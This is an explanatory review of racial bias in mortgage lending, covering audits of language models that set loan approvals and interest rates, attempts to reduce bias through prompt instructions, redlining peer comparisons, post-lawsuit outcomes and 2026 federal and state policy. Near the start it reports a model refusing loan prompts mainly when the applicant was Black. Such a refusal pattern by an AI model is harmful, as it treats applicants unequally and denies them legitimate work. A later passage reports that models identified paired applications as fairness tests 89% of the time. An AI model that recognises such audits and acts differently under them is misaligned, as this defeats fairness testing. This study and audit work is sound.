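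All eight models tested in 2024 recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and most recommended approving them less often. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. The reason given in its refusals was that the prompt included race, but a system that refuses to answer mainly when applicants are Black would also treat them unequally.

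The gaps shrank when Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with something a lender might really have on file:

| Information in the prompt | Approval gap (points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 35 |
| A typically Black or White name | 1.3 | 10 |
| The city with the highest or lowest Black share in the state | Not significant | 6 |

The city test is the closest to the neighbourhood pairs, but it includes a credit score and doesn't tell the model who lives there. Either difference could explain why its effect is so much smaller. Cities are also a weak signal of race, because in 12 states the Black shares of the two cities differ by less than 5 percentage points. A model might therefore respond to a census tract even if it barely responds to a city.

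Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt included income, debts and other financial details, every model charged Black applicants more on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. Command R charged them 23 basis points more with these details, but 97 basis points less when the prompt gave only a credit score and race. The direction of a model's apparent bias can therefore depend on what else is in the prompt, so results from Agarwal and colleagues' sparse prompts may not hold for a full loan file.

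Cook and Kazinnik also replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young. When the applications included full financial details, the gaps were 1 to 16 basis points. But almost all of Brigham Young's students are Mormon, so the models could have been reacting to religion.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the racial gaps are unlikely to maximise profits, partly because Black and White borrowers in their data fell behind on payments at similar rates. That comparison uses only 1,000 loans, all acquired by Freddie Mac. Elzayn and colleagues studied far more loans and found that Black borrowers defaulted much more often. The argument about profits is therefore weak, although setting loan prices by race would be illegal whether or not it was profitable.

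### Telling a model to be fair

Lenders might hope to solve the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such additions. The first told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. The second told it to use only financial information and ignore the tract. The third gave it the role of a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

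| Addition to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the tract | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the tract halved its gap, but no instruction helped all four models. The reasons for denial also became less informative. When told to comply with the law, the models gave "Other" as the reason significantly more often for minority tracts in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20 without that instruction.

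Bowen and colleagues had much more success by adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt, which eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. A version that referred to fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. GPT-4 Turbo is a more capable model, and its instruction came immediately before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, a separate block of general instructions, and used one text format for all four models instead of the format each model was trained on. They acknowledge that this can change how much the system message influences a model's output. The set-up may therefore partly explain the failures.

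Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions hide bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the influence of race, which reduced the interest rate gap by a third on average and by 70% at best. This method requires access to a model's internals, which lenders don't have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

### Tests of newer models

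Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are old enough to have been in Cook and Kazinnik's tests of July 2024, and newer models often show different racial gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched job applications. The only model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points, while every later model either showed no gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured minority applicants in a loan approval test, which would also be unlawful for a real lender.

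The model's age isn't the whole explanation, since the same model can evidently pass a test based on names and fail one based on tracts. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. They found no gap in approvals, even for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood test. Their prompts included a credit score but no information about the neighbourhood's residents.

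In the most recent study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. They combined 12 consumer credit files with 40 names and asked the models for a rating, a decision or a ranking. They did the same with job applications and medical cases. None of the 36 demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In lending, files with Black names scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, a very small difference even if it is real.

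Vohra and Ravikiran also found that such an audit can easily go wrong. In one part of the hiring test, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers noticed that those names had been paired with weaker applications. When they compared identical applications, the gap disappeared.

In another part of the study, the models ranked four copies of an application that differed only in the name and a minor detail, either a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they ranked all four equally every time. This is little evidence about redlining, because the neighbourhoods were matched rather than chosen to differ in racial makeup, and the test was easy to spot. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but they never did so when shown a single application. Showing one version at a time, as Agarwal and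 colleagues did, is therefore better, although a line giving the minority share might still reveal the purpose. None of these studies repeats the neighbourhood pairs with a leading model from 2026.

### What lenders use and what their buyers require

Cook and Kazinnik say that mortgage lenders don't normally let a language model decide applications, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk less well than established models. A survey that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that 38% of lenders used some form of AI in 2024, but that figure includes software other than language models.

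Document processing is a more common use. According to National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* (2026), one technology supplier has urged lenders to make sure they can trace data that AI extracts from borrowers' documents to its source. An extraction error could change a decision, and a test that starts from the recorded figures would not detect it.

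Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now have rules on AI for the lenders that sell them loans. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced a governance framework that took effect on March 3, 2026. The framework requires lenders to document how they use AI, ensure fairness, reduce bias and manage risks from suppliers, according to Lenders Compliance Group (2026). The bulletin also allows lenders to load Freddie Mac's rulebook into generative AI tools, another use that doesn't involve deciding applications.

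Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on April 8 and took effect on August 6. Lenders must have written policies on AI, review them at least once a year and hold suppliers to equivalent standards. If Fannie Mae asks, they must disclose what AI they use, its purpose and their safeguards. A lender that ignores these duties risks losing the ability to sell its loans, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*. But the April text, which Fannie Mae updated on October 21, doesn't prescribe any test for bias. A lender could comply with it without comparing a model's decisions, or its reasons, on two versions of the same application.

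## Redlining lawsuits and what lenders did afterwards

The audits described so far mostly examine what happens after someone applies for a loan. A lender that avoids a neighbourhood may receive hardly any applications from it, so redlining cases usually begin by counting applications.

### Comparing a lender with its peers

Investigators use HMDA data to calculate what share of a lender's applications and loans come from majority-minority tracts, where more than half of the residents belong to racial or ethnic minorities. They compare it with the share at similar lenders in the same market, known as peers. These invented figures show how the comparison works:

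| | The bank | Its peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Applications from majority-minority tracts | 60 (3%) | 2,400 (12%) |
| Approval rate in majority-minority tracts | 90% | 80% |
| Approval rate elsewhere | 90% | 90% |

If the bank had drawn 12% of its applications from majority-minority tracts, as its peers did, it would have received 240 instead of 60. The standard deviation from chance alone would be about 15, so chance can't explain the shortfall. But the bank approves 90% of applications in both kinds of tract, so an audit of approval rates would clear it, even though the same audit would flag its peers.

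Applications to peer lenders indicate demand. If few residents of these tracts wanted a mortgage, those lenders would also receive few applications. The comparison cannot detect redlining if every lender avoids the same tracts, because then none of them falls short of the others.

A shortfall doesn't establish a motive either. Redlining suits generally allege disparate treatment, so investigators also look at where the lender opened branches, placed loan officers and advertised. The lender may answer that it inherited its branches in a merger, or that it put them near its existing customers.

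### How discouragement raises the approval rate

The approval rate leaves out people who never apply. Suppose 200 residents of a neighbourhood want a mortgage. Half have strong finances and a 95% chance of approval, and the other half have a 55% chance. If all of them apply, the bank approves 150, or 75%.

Now suppose the bank has no branch nearby and doesn't advertise there, so only 40 of the stronger residents and 10 of the weaker ones apply. The bank approves about 44 of the 50, or 87%. Its approval rate is 12 percentage points higher, but it makes about 70% fewer loans.

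The same arithmetic works in reverse after a successful lawsuit. If the bank opens a branch and all 200 residents apply, its denial rate rises from 13% to 25%, although it makes more than three times as many loans. A rising denial rate can therefore mean that a remedy for redlining is working.

### Disputes over peers and markets

Analysts often count a lender as a peer if it receives between half and twice as many applications as the lender under investigation. The choice of peers can still be disputed, because different types of lender serve different places. Based on the 2024 shares given earlier, a bank that made 20% of its purchase loans in majority-minority tracts would be 9 percentage points below mortgage companies, 2 below other banks and 3 above credit unions.

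The bank could object to being compared with mortgage companies because they make many FHA loans, which the bank doesn't offer. The plaintiff could reply that the bank's choice of products is one of the ways it avoids minority borrowers. Both may be right, so a careful analysis would report the result for several sets of peers.

The boundary of the market matters as much. The bank in the first table might have received its applications like this:

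| | The bank's applications | From majority-minority tracts | Peers' share from such tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 1,900 | 50 (2.6%) | 3% |
| Central city | 100 | 10 (10%) | 25.5% |
| Whole area | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 12% |

The bank's share is within the range of chance if the market is the suburbs, but it is a quarter of its peers' share if the market is the whole metropolitan area. The bank would call itself a suburban lender, and the plaintiff would say that leaving out the city is the conduct at issue. This is the modifiable areal unit problem again, except that here one of the parties may have drawn the boundary.

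Courts seem to have had few chances to decide such questions. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) lists 14 redlining cases filed between 1994 and 2021, and in 13 of them the market was one or more metropolitan areas. All 14 ended with the lender paying into a fund, in amounts ranging from $600,000 for KleinBank in Minneapolis to $32.75 million for Hudson City Savings Bank in the New York and Philadelphia areas.

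### Denials before and after a lawsuit

Maury and colleagues used these and other cases to study whether lawsuits change lenders' decisions. They searched for fair lending actions from 1991 to 2023 and kept the government actions and class actions over home purchase loans. They left out lenders with very few Black applicants and lenders that another bank had acquired before the suit.

The paper gives the number of remaining cases as both 38 and 39, but its list has 38: 16 about pricing, 14 about redlining, seven about reverse redlining (targeting minority neighbourhoods with costly loans) and one about approvals. Two of the 38, KleinBank and a 1994 case against Chevy Chase Bank, also appear in the list of excluded cases.

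The researchers matched the cases to HMDA records of conventional purchase loans and compared the four years before each suit with the four years after it. Their design is a difference-in-differences with a third comparison added. Let G be the Black denial rate minus the White denial rate, adjusted for income, loan size and a few other traits. The estimated effect is

(G after − G before) at sued lenders − (G after − G before) at other lenders

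Subtracting the change at other lenders removes trends that affect the whole market. The regression also compares lenders within the same city and year.

At sued lenders, the adjusted gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 12.1 before the suit to about 8.3 afterwards. The gap averaged 9.0 points at other lenders. In the paper's summary, these results appear as Black denial rates 3 points higher than competitors' before litigation and nearly 4 points lower after it, but both numbers refer to the gap with White applicants. The share of applications that led to a loan also rose by 3.2 points for Black applicants relative to White ones.

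The effect differs greatly by type of case:

| Cases included | Gap before the suit, compared with other lenders (points) | Change after the suit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.1 | −3.9 |
| Pricing and approvals | +3.2 | −3.7 |
| Redlining | −1.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Reverse redlining | −1.3 (not significant) | +2.7 (not significant) |
| All except lenders also under regulators' orders | −2.8 | +0.8 (not significant) |

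The headline result therefore comes from pricing cases. Lenders accused of redlining had a slightly smaller gap than their competitors before the suit. Maury and colleagues suggest this may be because the lenders' few Black applicants came from mostly White neighbourhoods, as would happen if the lenders discouraged applications from Black neighbourhoods. The estimate of the change after redlining suits is also too imprecise to be useful, since it is compatible with both a fall of 4.5 points and a rise of 2.6.

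Denial rates are the wrong measure of redlining. Maury and colleagues expected applications from minority neighbourhoods to rise after a redlining suit, but they report only what happened to the applications lenders received. At First United Security Bank in Alabama, for example, the racial gap in denials rose by 58 points after the suit, but that estimate is based on only 17 applications from Black applicants in four years.

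The gap narrowed in 21 of the 25 cases that the researchers could examine separately and widened in the other four. Only two of the increases were statistically significant.

### What else could explain the change

The fall in denials of Black applicants is consistent with earlier discrimination, since a lender that stops discriminating should deny fewer of them. But a lender that had never discriminated might also approve more Black applicants after a suit, to avoid another one or to meet the settlement's terms. Some settlements set lending targets or require the lender to subsidise loans for minority borrowers.

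If governments tend to sue after an unusually bad year, part of the gap at sued lenders would have closed without a lawsuit. Four years before the suit, the gap was 2 points larger at sued lenders than at other lenders. It was about the same three years before, 2 points smaller two years before and 4 points larger in the final year before the suit.

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge. Fourteen of the cases involved lenders that were also under orders from bank regulators at around the same time, on matters such as risk management and foreclosures. Without these cases, the effect disappears. Maury and colleagues suggest that regulators may have issued orders where the gaps were widest, that lawsuits may work best alongside orders, or that the remaining sample was too small. The third explanation is unconvincing, because the estimate without these cases is precise enough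 to rule out a fall of 3.9 points.

The 14 excluded cases involve only eight banking groups, and five are against Wells Fargo. Ten date from 2007 to 2013, when the financial crisis was changing how large banks lent. The regression accounts for conditions in each city and year, but not for a national bank's decision to drop a risky product, which could narrow its racial gap even without a lawsuit. The suits against Wells Fargo also overlap, so some years come after one suit and before another.

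The study's data don't include credit scores. Maury and colleagues argue that this matters less when measuring a change over time than when measuring a gap in a single year, because the average difference in scores between racial groups has been fairly stable. That is reasonable for the market as a whole, but a lawsuit can change who applies to the lender being sued. A lender that starts advertising to Black borrowers could attract stronger or weaker applicants than before.

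The researchers cite loan sales as further evidence that the additional borrowers were creditworthy. After a suit, the share of loans that sued lenders sold to government-sponsored buyers such as Fannie Mae, which have strict standards, rose by 9.8 points for Black borrowers relative to White ones. But the share for White borrowers fell by 11.9 points compared with other lenders, so the share for Black borrowers also fell, by about 2 points, which undermines the argument.

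Maury and colleagues also looked at other lenders in cities where a local suit had taken place. These lenders' racial gap in denials fell by 1.0 point, significant only at the 10% level, while their gap in loans made per application narrowed by 1.5 points. They may have feared being sued next, or their applicants may have changed because the sued lender began to approve people who would otherwise have applied to its competitors. If the spillover is real, the main estimate is slightly too low, because some lenders in the comparison group also improved.

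The study gives reasonable evidence that large lenders narrowed their racial gaps after a combination of lawsuits and regulators' orders. It can't separate the effects of the two, and it provides little evidence about redlining.

### When enforcement fell

According to *Banks' Commitment to Social Responsibility in Lending* (Ballew and Pears, 2023), fair lending settlements by the Department of Justice fell from an average of $556 million per presidential term under Obama to $4.7 million under Trump. Ballew and Pears tested the effect of this sudden drop in enforcement by comparing lending before and after the change of government in 2017.

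Approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers didn't change, but the interest rates they paid rose relative to other borrowers'. The increase was larger at banks the government had penalised earlier and was concentrated in banks with over $10 billion in assets. Ballew and Pears conclude that some banks had changed their conduct only while someone was enforcing the law.

If so, an audit of approval rates would have missed the change. The inference holds only if borrowers' credit risk stayed the same, which HMDA data without credit scores can't confirm. The pricing data also became much more complete in 2018, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

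### Federal policy in 2026

The federal government has since moved further away from such cases. The CFPB's April rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rejected disparate impact and, most directly for redlining, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. The old rule's official commentary covered "acts or practices", which could include where a lender advertised or whom it hired to take applications. The new rule covers only statements, including images, and only if the lender knows or has reason to know that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging others.

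Under this standard, the bank in the first table could advertise only in the suburbs without breaking the discouragement rule. NCLC, which opposes the change, expects redlining to increase. It notes that borrowers can still sue under the Fair Housing Act and under older civil rights statutes, which require proof of intent.

The CFPB says in the preamble to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the ban on discouraging applicants should not apply merely because consumers formed a negative impression. A federal appeals court had upheld the broader ban in 2024, in a case against the lender Townstone. In 1991, Congress had told regulators to refer lenders to the Department of Justice for a pattern of "discouraging or denying applications".

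The CFPB's main argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA is that the act doesn't refer to the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under statutes that do. The earlier regulation relied instead on congressional reports from the 1970s. NCLC replies that ECOA uses the phrase "on the basis of", which it says the Supreme Court treated favourably in its first disparate-impact decision, and that Congress amended the act several times without objecting to the regulators' reading. The lawsuit to overturn the rule didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

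HUD gives two main reasons for its January proposal to remove its disparate-impact regulation. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so HUD says they should decide how the law treats disparate impact. It also cites a 2025 executive order opposing disparate-impact liability on the grounds that it treats unequal outcomes as discrimination even when everyone had an equal opportunity.

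In August, with the first proposal still not final, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. It argued that fear of liability pushes organisations to balance their decisions by race, which the Constitution generally forbids. This second change would probably have little effect on mortgages, because the underlying statute doesn't treat federal insurance or guarantees as funding.

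Defenders of the doctrine answer that lenders rarely announce their motives, so a test that requires proof of intent leaves many harmful and unnecessary policies in place. The empirical disagreement is about how often lenders respond to disparate-impact liability by finding a better policy rather than by adjusting decisions according to race. None of the lending studies discussed here measures that.

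The government has also tried to end existing redlining settlements and has failed at least once. Martinez (2026), in *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal*, reports that opponents pointed to millions of dollars left in the settlement's mortgage subsidy fund. Provident Bank, which bought Lakeland in 2024, had not yet paid it out.

The CFPB's rule also stops for-profit lenders from voluntarily reserving special credit programmes for people of a particular race or sex. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance encouraging such programmes in August. Two bank regulators have proposed lighter duties for smaller banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump admin revamp of anti-redlining law targets activist groups*.

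### State laws

States can enforce their own laws whatever the federal agencies decide. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September that civil rights protections in lending and housing remain enforceable.

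Maryland went further with HB 573, which the governor signed on May 26 and took effect on October 1. Agarwal (2026), in *Maryland HB 573*, an article for the compliance software company RiskExec, explains that the law prohibits housing practices with a discriminatory effect, including those that reinforce segregation. A lender can defend itself by showing that it had no discriminatory intent, that the practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, and that no less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

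Maryland law seems to put a heavier burden on lenders than the federal test does. If a bank refuses mortgages under $100,000, the plaintiff in a federal case may have to show that a better policy exists, whereas in Maryland, as Agarwal describes the defence, the bank would have to show that there is no better one.

The law doesn't provide for routine examinations. People who believe a lender has harmed them can complain to the state's civil rights commission and sue after 130 days, and the attorney general can investigate patterns. Complaints are poorly suited to redlining, because someone who never heard from a bank has no denial letter to complain about. These cases will probably depend on the attorney general, who can use HMDA data to look for missing applications.
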